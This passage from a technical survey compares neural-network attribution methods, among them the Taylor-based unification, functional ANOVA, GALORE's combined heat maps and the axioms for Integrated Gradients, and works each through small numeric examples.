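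For ε-LRP, the proof relies on Ancona and colleagues' result that the method equals Gradient × Input in ReLU networks. The theorem therefore uses the same linear model and applies only to ReLU networks, which generally have no useful Taylor series.

The results for DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP, LRP-αβ and Deep Taylor are limited in another way. They treat one unit as the output and the units of the previous layer as the inputs, and the weights can change when one combines several layers. For example, take

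y = (x1² + x2)² = x1⁴ + 2·x1²·x2 + x2².

At (1, 1) the output is 4, with separate effects of 1 and 1 and a joint effect of 2. Integrated Gradients assigns two thirds of the joint effect to x1 and one third to x2, which gives attributions of (2.33, 1.67). DeepLIFT first divides the 4 equally between x1² and x2, which both equal 1, and then assigns the share of x1² to x1. Its attributions are (2, 2), although it follows the same rule as Integrated Gradients within each layer.

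Products cause a further problem because the theorem covers only units that apply an activation function to a weighted sum. DeepLIFT's attributions of (5, 2) for the running function fail complete allocation, even though the table lists the method as satisfying it.

### Networks without a useful Taylor series

A ReLU network consists of linear pieces joined at kinks. It has no derivative at a kink, and anywhere else its Taylor series describes only the piece that contains the baseline. The network from the section on the chain rule, 3·ReLU(2·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 1), outputs 0 at and around (0, 0), so all its derivatives there are zero. The Taylor series around (0, 0) therefore gives 0 at (1, 2), where the true output is 6.

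Deng and colleagues reply in a footnote that softplus, the smoothed version of ReLU, can give insight into how ReLU networks work. This helps only in part, because the closer softplus is to ReLU, the smaller the changes its series can describe. Around z = 0, the series for standard softplus converges only for z between about −3.14 and 3.14. If softplus is made sharp enough to stay within 0.01 of ReLU everywhere, its series converges only within about 0.045 of zero.

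Their experiments don't test this difficulty. They trained a second-order polynomial and a three-layer network with sigmoid units on handwritten digits, and compared the attributions the theory predicted with those the methods produced. They used only first- and second-order terms and set the baseline to the input plus a little random noise.

| Method | Error, polynomial | Error, sigmoid network |
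|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0% | 0% |
| Occlusion, one pixel | 0% | 2.46% |
| Occlusion, 2 × 2 patches | 0% | 2.36% |
| Prediction Difference | 0% | 2.69% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.12% | 0.82% |
| Expected Gradients | 0.16% | 0.90% |
| Shapley value | 0% | 1.18% |

The errors for the polynomial had to be almost zero because it has no higher-order terms, and the remaining error comes from approximating the integral. The result for Gradient × Input is zero by definition. The small errors for the sigmoid network are more informative, but a short series works best close to the point of expansion, so we can infer little from them about a black baseline, which is usually far from the photograph.

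Much of the framework still holds without the series. The Harsanyi dividend can be computed from only the outputs for images with hidden parts, so it works for any network. In the tiny ReLU network, the separate effects are 3 and 0 and the joint effect is 3, for a total of 6. The weights for occlusion and the Shapley value are also still exact, because they depend only on which parts belong to a set.

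The explanation of Integrated Gradients no longer applies, because the method's weights depend on exponents. In the earlier example of min(x1, x2) at (5, 2), both separate effects are zero and the joint effect is 2. The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally, giving (1, 1), but no exponents can explain why Integrated Gradients gives (0, 2).

The effects also depend on the baseline, even for a smooth function. If the baseline is (1, 0), region 2 has a separate effect of 2 and no joint effect remains. An earlier paper by the same group, *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021), included an unbiased baseline among its three principles. The 2023 version drops this requirement and splits the earlier principle of correct assignment into two.

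### Functional ANOVA

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, make the choice of baseline part of the framework. Functional ANOVA, short for analysis of variance, is a statistical technique for splitting a function into effects of single inputs and groups of inputs. The effect of a set S is

f_S(x) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)] − Σ f_T(x), summed over all smaller sets T within S.

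The effect of a set S of input parts is the average output when the parts in S keep their values and the rest are drawn from a chosen distribution, minus the effects of all smaller sets within S. The subtraction leaves what only the whole set produces. For the empty set, the effect is the average output when every part is drawn from that distribution.

Fumagalli and colleagues consider three distributions, which match removal methods described earlier: a fixed baseline, independent (marginal) draws and conditional draws. They prove that the baseline version gives the same effects as the Taylor series whenever the series represents the model.

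Their second choice concerns how much of the joint effects an attribution should include:

- A **pure** effect includes none of them. It is the change in output when one adds the part to an empty input.
- A **partial** effect includes an equal share of each, which gives the Shapley value.
- A **full** effect includes all of them. It is the change in output when one removes the part from the complete input, as in occlusion.

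For the running function, suppose again that both regions are visible in half of the training images and black in the other half. The attributions at (1, 1) are:

| Hidden regions | Output with nothing visible | Joint effect | Pure | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 2 | (3, 0) | (4, 1) | (5, 2) |
| Mid-grey | 1.75 | 0.75 | (1.75, 0.75) | (2.125, 1.125) | (2.5, 1.5) |
| Marginal | 2.5 | 1 | (1.5, 0) | (2, 0.5) | (2.5, 1) |
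| Conditional | 2.5 | −2.5 | (2.5, 2.5) | (1.25, 1.25) | (0, 0) |

In the last row, either region reveals the other, so the joint effect of −2.5 corrects for counting the same information twice. The pure effects are larger than the full effects here, but smaller with a black baseline.

As before, the marginal and conditional versions agree if the inputs are independent. If the model is also linear in each input separately, both agree with a baseline set to the average input. The running function does not meet this second condition because it contains a square. With two independent regions, each visible half the time, its average output is 2, while its output for the average input, a mid-grey image, is 1.75.

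The framework can measure the effect of a group of inputs, or only the interaction among them. It can also measure effects on the variance of the output across a dataset or on the model's average loss, instead of on a single prediction. Permutation tests, for example, measure a full effect on the loss.

Fumagalli and colleagues turn these options into four questions for the user:

1. Should the explanation cover one prediction or the model's general behaviour?
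2. Should it describe single inputs, groups or interactions?
3. How much should the distribution of the data influence it?
4. How much should joint effects influence it?

The choice of effect also changes the amount of computation. If we can compute the average output for any set of visible parts, a pure or full effect requires only two of these averages, while an exact partial effect for n parts requires all 2ⁿ.

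Under their three principles, Deng and colleagues fault occlusion for assigning a joint effect to several inputs at once. In functional ANOVA, occlusion is instead a full effect, which users can choose if it suits their question.

Functional ANOVA describes gradient methods less precisely. Fumagalli and colleagues list Integrated Gradients as a partial effect alongside the Shapley value, but their formula for partial effects gives (4, 1) and cannot produce (3.67, 1.33). They acknowledge that some gradient methods work at a finer level than these effects, and that LIME fits only loosely because it weights altered inputs by distance. They label Gradient × Input "more than full". This matches the calculation above, in which Gradient × Input counts the joint effect once for region 1 and twice for region 2.

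The first experiment uses a function with known effects, 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3, and adds a fourth input that has no influence on the output. At (1, 1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, x1 has a pure effect of 2, a partial effect of 2.83 and a full effect of 4. When the correlation between the inputs was 0.9, the conditional version gave all four inputs equally high pure effects, including the one with no influence. The full effects were small because the other inputs could make up for any missing one. The effects in the baseline version did not change with the correlation.

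In another experiment, the model being explained predicted house prices in California. Median income had a strong full effect on the variance of the predictions, mainly through its interactions with latitude and longitude. Its pure effect was almost zero, so someone who looked only at pure effects would conclude that income hardly mattered.

The choice of effect can even change a word's colour in a heat map. A sentiment model trained on film reviews gave the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" a score of 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.54 at the baseline. The word "but" lowered the score by itself, so its pure effect was negative. Its partial and full effects were positive because they include its strong positive interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable". These interactions may arise because "bad, but" signals that praise will follow. If blue marks negative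 values and red marks positive ones, "but" would be blue in a map of pure effects and red in a map of Shapley values.

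## GALORE: combining heat maps to answer "why" and "why not"

A heat map for one class often fails to show what separates that class from a similar one. In a photograph of a cardinal, the maps for "cardinal" and "summer tanager" both tend to cover the whole bird. Wang and Vasconcelos (2023), in *A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions*, compare such a map to explaining that a vehicle is a truck by listing its wheels, seats, headlights and flatbed. The list is correct, but a car has all of these parts except the flatbed.

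The GALORE framework combines several heat maps of the same image: one for the predicted class, one or more for other classes, and one for a confidence score, which measures from 0 to 1 how certain the classifier is of its prediction. SHAP and functional ANOVA relate attribution methods to one another, whereas GALORE accepts any attribution method and relates the questions users ask about a prediction. To answer "why?", it marks regions that fit more than one class. To answer "why not?", it marks regions that separate the predicted class from a counter class, an alternative the user chooses.

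### Multiplying the maps

The value of a GALORE map at one location is

M = mα(a(h_y)) · Π mβ(a(h_c)) · mγ(a(s)), with the product Π taken over all classes c in a set C.

Here h_y is the output for the predicted class, h_c is the output for another class, and s is the confidence score. The attribution method a turns each of these into a heat map. The functions mα, mβ and mγ determine whether each map enters the product unchanged, reversed, or replaced with 1, which leaves it out.

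Wang and Vasconcelos compute the maps at the last convolutional layer, so each location is one cell of a coarse grid. By default they use Gradient × Input, with that layer's activations as the input. They then rescale each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1.

Rescaling stops one map from dominating the product because its numbers are larger, but it also discards information. Attributions of (4, 0, −4) become (1, 0.5, 0), so a location with no effect gets half the maximum. The map for a class with a probability of 0.1% covers the same range as the map for the predicted class. Rescaling also breaks completeness. For the running function, the different attributions from occlusion, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients all become (1, 0).

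Consider three locations in a photograph of a bird. Location 1 is a wing that looks much the same in two species, location 2 is a throat that differs between them, and location 3 is background. Suppose the rescaled maps are:

| Map | Wing | Throat | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class, a(h_y) | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Counter class, a(h_c) | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Confidence, a(s) | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Lack of confidence, a(1 − s) | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |

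The last row is 1 minus the row above it. Anything that raises s lowers 1 − s by the same amount, so the gradient changes sign. Rescaling then turns each value v into 1 − v. This does not hold for Grad-CAM, because it sets negative values to zero before the rescaling.

Four kinds of map follow from the general formula:

- An **attributive** map is the ordinary heat map, a(h_y) = (1, 0.8, 0).
- A **self-aware** map multiplies it by the confidence map, a(h_y)·a(s) = (0.3, 0.8, 0). The throat now ranks above the wing.
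- A **discriminant** map also includes the reversed map of the counter class, a(h_y)·[1 − a(h_c)]·a(s). The three products are 1·0·0.3, 0.8·0.8·1 and 0·1·0, which gives (0, 0.64, 0).
- An **ambiguity** map multiplies the maps of two classes by the map for lack of confidence, a(h_y)·a(h_c)·a(1 − s). The products are 1·1·0.7, 0.8·0.2·0 and 0·0·1, which gives (0.7, 0, 0).

The discriminant map highlights the throat, and the ambiguity map highlights the wing. The background supports neither class, so neither map highlights it, even though it has the highest value in the map for lack of confidence.

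### Deliberative and counterfactual explanations

A deliberative explanation answers "why?" with a list of ambiguous regions. GALORE computes an ambiguity map for each of the ten possible pairs of the five most probable classes. For each pair, it reports the locations above a threshold together with the two classes. *Deliberative Explanations* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2019) introduced these maps and called each region with its pair of classes an insecurity.

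The predicted class doesn't have to be one of the pair. In a photograph that the network labels "pelagic cormorant", one insecurity covers the head, which resembles the heads of Brandt's cormorants and common ravens. Wang and Vasconcelos suggest that doctors could use such lists. If a network diagnoses emphysema from a lung scan, the doctor could see which regions would also fit "normal" or "fibrosis".

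GALORE ranks the regions by strength, which is the average of the map's values inside each one. In the example, thresholding the ambiguity map at 0.5 leaves only the wing, which has a strength of 0.7. On bird photographs, stronger regions matched the annotated parts more precisely.

A counterfactual explanation answers "why not?" by showing the user's image beside a random image of the counter class. GALORE computes a discriminant map for each image, swapping the roles of the two classes between them, and adjusts the thresholds so that both highlighted regions have the same size. In one example, the regions cover the throat and bill of two albatrosses. The Laysan albatross has a white throat and a yellow bill, while the sooty albatross has a black throat and bill.

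Both kinds of explanation extend to more classes by multiplying in more maps. An ambiguity map for three classes includes three class maps, and a discriminant map for two counter classes includes two reversed maps. Each extra map lowers a value or leaves it unchanged. A location with 0.7 in every map gets 0.34 in an ambiguity map for two classes and 0.24 in one for three, so strengths are comparable only between explanations that combine the same number of maps.

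### Three confidence scores

Wang and Vasconcelos try three ways of measuring confidence. With h_k as the probability of class k and K as the number of classes, these are:

- the **softmax score**, which is the highest class probability;
- the **certainty score**, 1 + (1/log K)·Σ h_k·log h_k, which is 1 if one class has all the probability and 0 if all classes are equally probable;
- the **easiness score**, 1 minus the difficulty that a second network predicts for the image. This network trains together with the classifier.

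For three classes with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0), the softmax score is 0.5 and the certainty score is 0.37. If the probabilities are (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), the softmax score stays at 0.5 but the certainty score falls to 0.05. The certainty score is therefore higher for an even tie between two classes than for a clear favourite with two less likely classes, which is a drawback for a method that looks for ties.

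The softmax score has a more basic problem. It is the highest class probability, which is also the probability of the predicted class, so both maps start from the same gradient and are identical if they come from the same layer. Multiplying them only squares each value. In the example, the self-aware map becomes (1, 0.64, 0), which ranks the locations in the same order as the ordinary map.

The duplication does more harm when the ambiguity map includes the predicted class. The lack-of-confidence map is then the reversed map of the predicted class, (0, 0.2, 1), and the product becomes (0, 0.032, 0). The wing, which both species share, disappears from the product because it matters so much for the predicted class.

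This may help explain an experimental result. Confidence scores improved every kind of explanation, but only the easiness score improved deliberative ones. Wang and Vasconcelos conclude that a classifier's own estimate of difficulty isn't always reliable. For the softmax score, the problem may be the formula itself.

The easiness score also worked best for the other explanations, except for counterfactual explanations with a randomly chosen counter class. In that case, the two classes usually look so different that confidence adds little. The gains were larger when the classes were similar, because their heat maps then overlap and the confidence map is needed to separate them.

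Using a second network has two drawbacks. Part of the explanation describes what makes an image difficult for that network, which may not be what the classifier relies on. The two networks also train together, so someone with a finished classifier can't add the best-performing score without further training.

### Subtracting the maps

A simpler way to compare two classes is to subtract one map from the other. In the example, this gives (1 − 1, 0.8 − 0.2, 0 − 0) = (0, 0.6, 0), which highlights the throat without using a confidence map.

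The earliest way of combining heat maps was to subtract one from another. LRP can give nearly the same map for two classes in one photograph. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) shows this with a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, where the LRP map for each class highlighted both animals. A contrastive version of LRP, which uses subtraction, highlighted only the zebra for "zebra".

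If a location has the value u for the predicted class and v for the counter class, GALORE computes u·(1 − v) before it applies the confidence map. This exceeds the difference u − v by v·(1 − u), which is 0.04 for the throat. The excess can change the ranking of locations. A location with 0.5 in both maps gets 0.25 from the product and 0 from subtraction, while a location with 0.2 for the predicted class and 0 for the counter class gets 0.2 from both. The product therefore ranks the first location higher, even though it supports both classes equally and the second supports only the predicted class.

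Subtraction also keeps negative values. If a location has a value of 0.2 for the predicted class and 1 for the counter class, the difference is −0.8, which marks it as evidence for the counter class. GALORE gives that location 0, the same as empty background, and needs a second image to show what the counter class looks like.

Wang and Vasconcelos argue that multiplying the maps measures their agreement, since a location scores high only if it has a high value in every map. They also compare the product to a joint probability, which equals the product of the separate probabilities when the events are independent. But they acknowledge that the maps are not independent and call the product an efficient approximation. The approximation can be far off with the softmax score, which counts one map twice.

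### Explaining probabilities instead of raw scores

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, extend subtraction to all classes at once. For a target class t, they subtract a weighted average of the other maps:

weighted contrast = φ_t − Σ α_s·φ_s, with α_s = p_s/(1 − p_t).

Here φ_s is the map for the raw score of class s, and p_s is the probability of that class. The weights add up to 1 and are largest for the most plausible alternatives. Two older rules are max contrast, which subtracts only the strongest alternative, and mean contrast, which weights all alternatives equally.

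To compare the three rules, treat the example maps as attributions for raw scores and add a third class with the map (0, 0.8, 0). If the probabilities are 0.5 for the predicted class, 0.4 for the counter class and 0.1 for the third, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2:

| Rule | Wing | Throat | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max contrast | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Mean contrast | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Weighted contrast | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0 |

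Mean contrast ranks the wing first because it gives the unlikely third class as much influence as the counter class. With 200 bird species, it averages over so many irrelevant classes that the result barely differs from the ordinary map.

Weighted contrast needs no separate map for each class. The softmax function has the slopes

∂p_t/∂y_t = p_t·(1 − p_t) and ∂p_t/∂y_s = −p_t·p_s,

where y is the raw score. By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability is therefore

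∇p_t = p_t·(1 − p_t)·[∇y_t − Σ α_s·∇y_s].

The expression in square brackets is the weighted contrast. Explaining the probability instead of the raw score therefore gives a contrastive map, up to a constant factor, in a single backward pass. Wang and Wang prove the same for Gradient × Input and for Grad-CAM without its final step of dropping negative values. Shrikumar and colleagues' advice to explain the score before softmax is therefore better suited to answering "why this class?" than "why this class and not another?".

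This result affects GALORE because its formulas define h as a probability. When only two classes are plausible, their probabilities add up to about 1, so whatever raises one lowers the other. After rescaling, the counter map is the reverse of the predicted-class map. GALORE then reverses the counter map again, so it multiplies the predicted-class map by itself. With the softmax score, the discriminant map becomes the cube of that map and ranks locations in the same order. The ambiguity map also stops working as intended, because no location can have high values for both classes.

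GALORE therefore makes more sense with raw scores. Wang and Vasconcelos may have used them in practice, since they describe the maps of the most probable classes as very similar, whereas maps of probabilities should differ sharply when two classes dominate. Any study that uses the framework should state whether its maps explain raw scores or probabilities. According to Wang and Wang, popular software often applies methods designed for probabilities to raw scores.

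One test of weighted contrast blurred bird photographs everywhere except the regions that a Grad-CAM map marked as positive for the network's second choice. Before blurring, the second choice had 29% of the probability shared by the top two classes. This rose to 41% with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 78% with the contrastive version.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment and obtained 46% and 76%. They confirmed the main results, although their heat maps looked different and they had to correct an equation in another experiment. They also note that the outcome is unsurprising, because a map that explains the probability should be better at finding regions that change it.

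The advantage largely disappears when one class dominates. For images where the second class had a probability below 10%, the first choice kept 98% of the shared probability with either map after the same kind of blurring. One reason may be that the attributions for a dominant class tend to be three to four times as large as the others, so subtracting the others changes little. Eriksson and colleagues suggest rescaling the maps before subtracting them. GALORE already does this, so it can still compare a confident prediction with an unlikely class, such as the correct label of a misclassified image.

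### Bird parts and scene objects as ground truth

Nobody knows in advance which regions of a photograph are ambiguous to a network, so Wang and Vasconcelos instead use annotations to check whether the highlighted regions contain parts that are similar, or that differ, between the two classes.

They use two datasets:

- **CUB200** contains photographs of 200 bird species. Annotators marked the positions of 15 parts, such as the beak, throat and tail, and recorded attributes such as their colours.
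- **ADE20K** contains more than 1,000 types of scene, with outlines for 150 kinds of object. Here the objects serve as the parts of a scene.

For birds, the similarity of two species in one part is

similarity = exp(−[KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)]),

where P and Q describe how often each attribute occurs in the two species and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Identical distributions have a similarity of 1. If 90% of one species have white throats and 10% have black ones, and the shares are reversed in the other species, the similarity is 0.03. The top 20% of all combinations of a part and two species count as ambiguous, and the remaining 80% count as discriminant.

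For scenes, an object is ambiguous if it is common in both scene types, and discriminant if it occurs in only one. A highlighted region on ADE20K scores well if it overlaps the outline of such an object. On CUB200, precision is the fraction of parts inside the region that are correct, and recall is the fraction of correct parts that the region contains.

These tests measure how well the maps agree with people's descriptions of birds and scenes, so they don't measure faithfulness. If a network tells two seabirds apart by the water behind them, a faithful map should highlight the water, where CUB200 has no annotated parts. This could easily happen, since Eriksson and colleagues found that contrastive maps for one bird photograph concentrated on a few background spots, which suggested that the network relied on them. Wang and Vasconcelos call the background an irrelevant cue when a competing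 method highlights it, but one can't tell whether the method or the network is at fault without changing the image.

### Results for attribution methods and networks

The deliberative tests used the 100 hardest test images from each dataset. For the counterfactual tests, Wang and Vasconcelos simulated two kinds of user. Beginners chose a random counter class, while advanced users chose the class predicted by AlexNet, a small older network, because its mistakes tend to be plausible alternatives.

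The GALORE paper compared five attribution methods: Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients with 50 steps, Grad-CAM, SHAP and Score-CAM, which weights feature maps using forward passes instead of gradients. The other four always did better than Gradient × Input, but the differences were small, and none of the four was consistently best. GALORE therefore gives little help in choosing an attribution method. The test may also miss real differences, because it uses rescaled maps and checks only which locations lie above a threshold.

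The networks compared were VGG16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet for deliberative explanations, and just VGG16 and ResNet-50 for counterfactual ones. On the bird images, ResNet-50's regions matched the annotated parts much better than VGG16's, although the two networks were about equally accurate. On the scene images, where accuracy was below 60%, there was no clear difference. Wang and Vasconcelos infer that ResNet-50 uses more human-like cues. This inference requires the maps to be equally faithful to both networks, which the tests didn't establish.

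At the same recall, ambiguity maps for three classes were more precise than those for two. This is surprising, since more classes should make the task harder. Wang and Vasconcelos suggest that the three classes shared many attributes, so a third map reduced the risk of missing a shared part.

They also checked that the explanations were stable and depended on training. After image shifts of up to 10 pixels, the old and new regions almost always overlapped by more than 75%. Networks with random weights scored worse than trained ones with every attribution method.

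### Speed compared with a search

The main competitor was a method that Goyal and colleagues published in 2019. It searches an image of the counter class for the grid cell that most raises the probability of that class when pasted into the network's features for the user's image. It repeats this until the prediction changes.

The search can replace any cell of one image with any cell of the other, so a 14 by 14 grid allows 38,416 swaps at each step and a 7 by 7 grid allows 2,401. GALORE needs only a few backward passes for each image. *SCOUT* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2020), which introduced the discriminant maps, reports a speed of 26.51 images per second for them on VGG16 and 0.02 for the search, a speed-up of more than 1,000 times. On ResNet-50, which has the coarser grid, the speeds were 78.54 and 1.13, a speed-up of more than 50 times.

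The differences in accuracy were much smaller. The highlighted regions were a single grid cell, about 0.5% of the image on VGG16 and 2% on ResNet-50, because the search was too slow for larger ones. Part overlap measures how well the parts highlighted in the two images match:

| Network and simulated user | Precision, search | Precision, SCOUT | Part overlap, search | Part overlap, SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
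| VGG16, beginner | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| VGG16, advanced | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-50, beginner | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50, advanced | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Both methods have high precision for beginners, but it is close to chance. Because 80% of all combinations of a part and two species count as correct, a random choice would score about 0.8 if every part were equally likely to be highlighted. The rows for advanced users are more useful for comparing the methods, since similar species differ in fewer parts. *SCOUT* has a modest lead in precision in those rows.

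This comparison used the softmax score to keep the models the same size. As explained above, that score's map largely duplicates the map of the predicted class, so these results provide little evidence about the value of a separate measure of confidence.

The search ends with a set of changes that make the network predict the counter class, so their effect has been tested on the network. GALORE's counterfactual explanation shows where two classes differ according to the heat maps. GALORE is faster partly because it never swaps the highlighted regions or checks how that would affect the prediction.

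### Two studies with people

The first study tested whether people and the algorithm identify the same regions as ambiguous. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw one region of a bird photograph and examples of five species. They chose the two species the region most likely belonged to or, about 12% of the time, answered "don't know".

| Agreement on the two species | GALORE's regions | Random crops of the same size |
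|---|---|---|
| Between workers | 59.4% | 33.7% |
| Between workers and the algorithm | 51.9% | 26.3% |

Random guessing would match the algorithm's pair 10% of the time, because five species form ten pairs. Agreement was well above that even for random crops, probably because the two species usually resemble the bird overall. The rise to 51.9% for the algorithm's regions suggests that those regions also look ambiguous to people. Wang and Vasconcelos go further, suggesting that the network's deliberation correlates with human reasoning, but a region can be ambiguous to people and to a network for different reasons.

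The second study used counterfactual explanations to teach people to tell two warblers apart. The species, *Setophaga citrina* and the Kentucky warbler, vary a lot in appearance and can't be distinguished by colour alone. Before training, the learners answered "don't know" for all 20 test images. They then studied 10 pairs of photographs in which everything except the highlighted regions was dark, and took a test with 20 new questions:

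| Regions visible during training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| GALORE's regions | 95% |
| Random regions | 60% |
| Whole image | 77% |

The comparison with whole images is the most informative, because those learners could see everything that the GALORE group saw and more. Their lower score suggests that the regions directed attention to useful details. However, Wang and Vasconcelos don't report the number of participants in either study, so readers can't tell how much of the differences could be due to chance. The teaching results already appear in *SCOUT*, so the 2023 paper doesn't independently replicate them.

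Even with many participants, this experiment would measure how useful the heat maps are for teaching, not how faithful they are to the network. A field guide that circles the distinguishing marks of two species might teach people just as well, although its circles have nothing to do with any network.

### Later contrastive maps

*Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) criticises both *SCOUT* and the search by Goyal and colleagues for sometimes matching different body parts, such as a wing in one image and a head in the other. GALORE has no rule against such mismatches because it computes each image's map separately. The low part overlap in the table supports the criticism, although Wang and Vasconcelos report that the overlap rises to about 0.5 when the regions cover 10% of the image on VGG16 or 20% on ResNet-50.

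Vandenhende and colleagues keep the search but add a second network that recognises similar parts without needing part labels. They consider only the 10% of swaps with the most similar content, which makes the search about ten times faster and lets it use several images of the counter class. In their own teaching experiment, people learned bird species better from these explanations than from those of the two earlier methods.

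Other work changes what the map compares:

- Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, obtain contrastive maps by altering the image. In a user study, participants reported more confidence with these maps than with standard ones.
- *Finer-CAM* (2025) compares the target class with similar classes and lets the user set the strength of the comparison. In the three-location example, subtracting only half of the counter map would give (0.5, 0.7, 0), which still shows most of the bird but puts the throat first.
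- *DiffCAM* (2025) compares an image with a reference group of real examples. The group can be the counter class, but it can also consist of images from the same class, which GALORE's class maps can't represent.

None of the three networks in GALORE's tests is a transformer. The formula could use any map that assigns values to image patches, including one from AttnLRP, but results with weighted contrast suggest that the choice of map would matter more than it did for convolutional networks. Eriksson and colleagues applied contrastive Grad-CAM to a vision transformer trained on photographs of food, and most of the maps seemed unrelated to the image. Gradient-weighted attention rollout worked better. In a picture containing both pad thai and rice, it highlighted the noodles for one class and the rice for the other, and explaining the probability made the maps more detailed. These are selected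 examples, judged by eye. A poor map is a greater risk for GALORE than for subtraction, because a single one can set the product to zero at the locations that matter.

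## What theorems say about choosing a method

GALORE works with any attribution method, so its user still has to pick one. Some researchers have tried to settle the choice by listing axioms, which are properties a good method should have, and looking for a proof that only one method has them all. Others have proved that methods with popular properties can't answer some of the questions people use heat maps to answer.

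### Axioms beyond completeness

Sundararajan and colleagues combine completeness with four other axioms:

- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in only one part and the outputs differ, that part must get a nonzero attribution. A second half of the axiom matches the dummy axiom for Shapley values: a part that the function doesn't depend on must get zero.
- **Linearity.** If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions must be the same weighted sum of theirs. In the running function, Integrated Gradients gives (3, 0) for 3·x1 and (0.67, 1.33) for 2·x1·x2², which add up to its (3.67, 1.33) for the whole.
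- **Symmetry.** Suppose that swapping two parts never changes the output. If the two parts also have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal attributions.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions.

Completeness guarantees the first half of sensitivity, as long as parts of the input that equal their baseline get zero attribution. The plain gradient fails this half wherever the output has levelled off. LIME isn't guaranteed to satisfy it either, because all of its altered copies of the input may fall in the flat region.

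Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate a failure of implementation invariance with two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)).

The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when x1 is below 1, and both networks then output 0, so f and g are the same function. At (3, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the output is 1. DeepLIFT gives different attributions for the two networks:

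- In f, the inner sum rises from −1 to 1, so the ratio for the outer ReLU is 0.5. The attributions are (1.5, −0.5).
- In g, the ratio for the outer ReLU is 1 and the ratio for ReLU(x1 − 1) is 2/3. The attributions are (2, −1).

Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. The random starting weights can determine which network training produces, and so can affect DeepLIFT's attributions.

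Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also gives different attributions for the two networks, but this depends on whether its denominators include biases. If they omit biases, LRP gives the same numbers as DeepLIFT here. If they include biases, ε-LRP equals Gradient × Input in any ReLU network and gives (3, −1) for both networks.

With other activation functions, ε-LRP breaks the axiom even when it includes the biases. For example, the sigmoid of z equals 0.5 + 0.5·tanh(z/2). At z = 0.01, ε-LRP assigns the whole output of 0.5025 to z if the network uses the sigmoid, but assigns 0.0025 to z and 0.5 to the bias if it uses the tanh version.

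Implementation invariance suits questions about the function a network computes. Someone studying how networks compute a function may have good reason to treat two networks differently even when their outputs are the same for every input.

### The uniqueness claim for Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues used these axioms to argue that Integrated Gradients is a natural choice. They considered path methods, which follow some route from the baseline to the input and add up the slopes along the way:

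attribution of part i = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt,

where γ(t) is the point on the route at time t. Integrated Gradients takes the straight line. Raising one region at a time gives the two orders behind the Shapley value, (3, 2) and (5, 0) for the running function.

Their argument has two steps:

1. Path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the second half of sensitivity.
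2. Integrated Gradients is the only path method that satisfies symmetry.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) explains that both steps fail as stated and shows how to repair them.

Step 1 leaves out other methods that satisfy the same axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves note that averages over several routes also satisfy them. The Shapley value with a fixed baseline is one such average, taken over all routes that change one part at a time.

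Some methods that qualify aren't averages. One takes 1.5 times the attributions from raising region 1 first and subtracts half of those from raising region 2 first. For x1·x2 at (1, 1), this gives (−0.5, 1.5), so region 1 gets a negative attribution although raising it never lowers the output.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn exclude such cases with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It says that no attribution may be negative if the output never falls along any route that moves each part from its baseline value to its actual value without reversing. An earlier theorem by Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn shows that the methods satisfying this axiom together with linearity, completeness and the dummy axiom are exactly those that average over such routes.

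For the running function, these axioms give region 1 all of the 3 from 3·x1 and allow neither region a negative share of the joint effect of 2. Region 1 therefore gets between 3 and 5. This excludes attributions such as (23, −18), which Deng and colleagues' three allocation principles permit, but still allows (3, 2), (3.67, 1.33), (4, 1) and (5, 0).

Step 2 fails because symmetry applies only when the two regions have equal values, as Lerma and Lucas pointed out in 2021. A method could follow the straight line at (1, 1) but raise region 1 first at (1, 2). For x1·x2 at (1, 2), the straight line assigns 1 to each region, while the other route assigns 0 to region 1 and 2 to region 2. Symmetry allows both results.

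Another axiom, affine scale invariance, fixes this by requiring attributions to stay the same when an input's units change. A model that takes temperatures in Celsius should get the same attributions as an equivalent model that takes Fahrenheit. In the example, measuring x2 in units twice as large turns the input (1, 2) into (1, 1) and the function into 2·x1·x2. Symmetry now applies and requires attributions of (1, 1).

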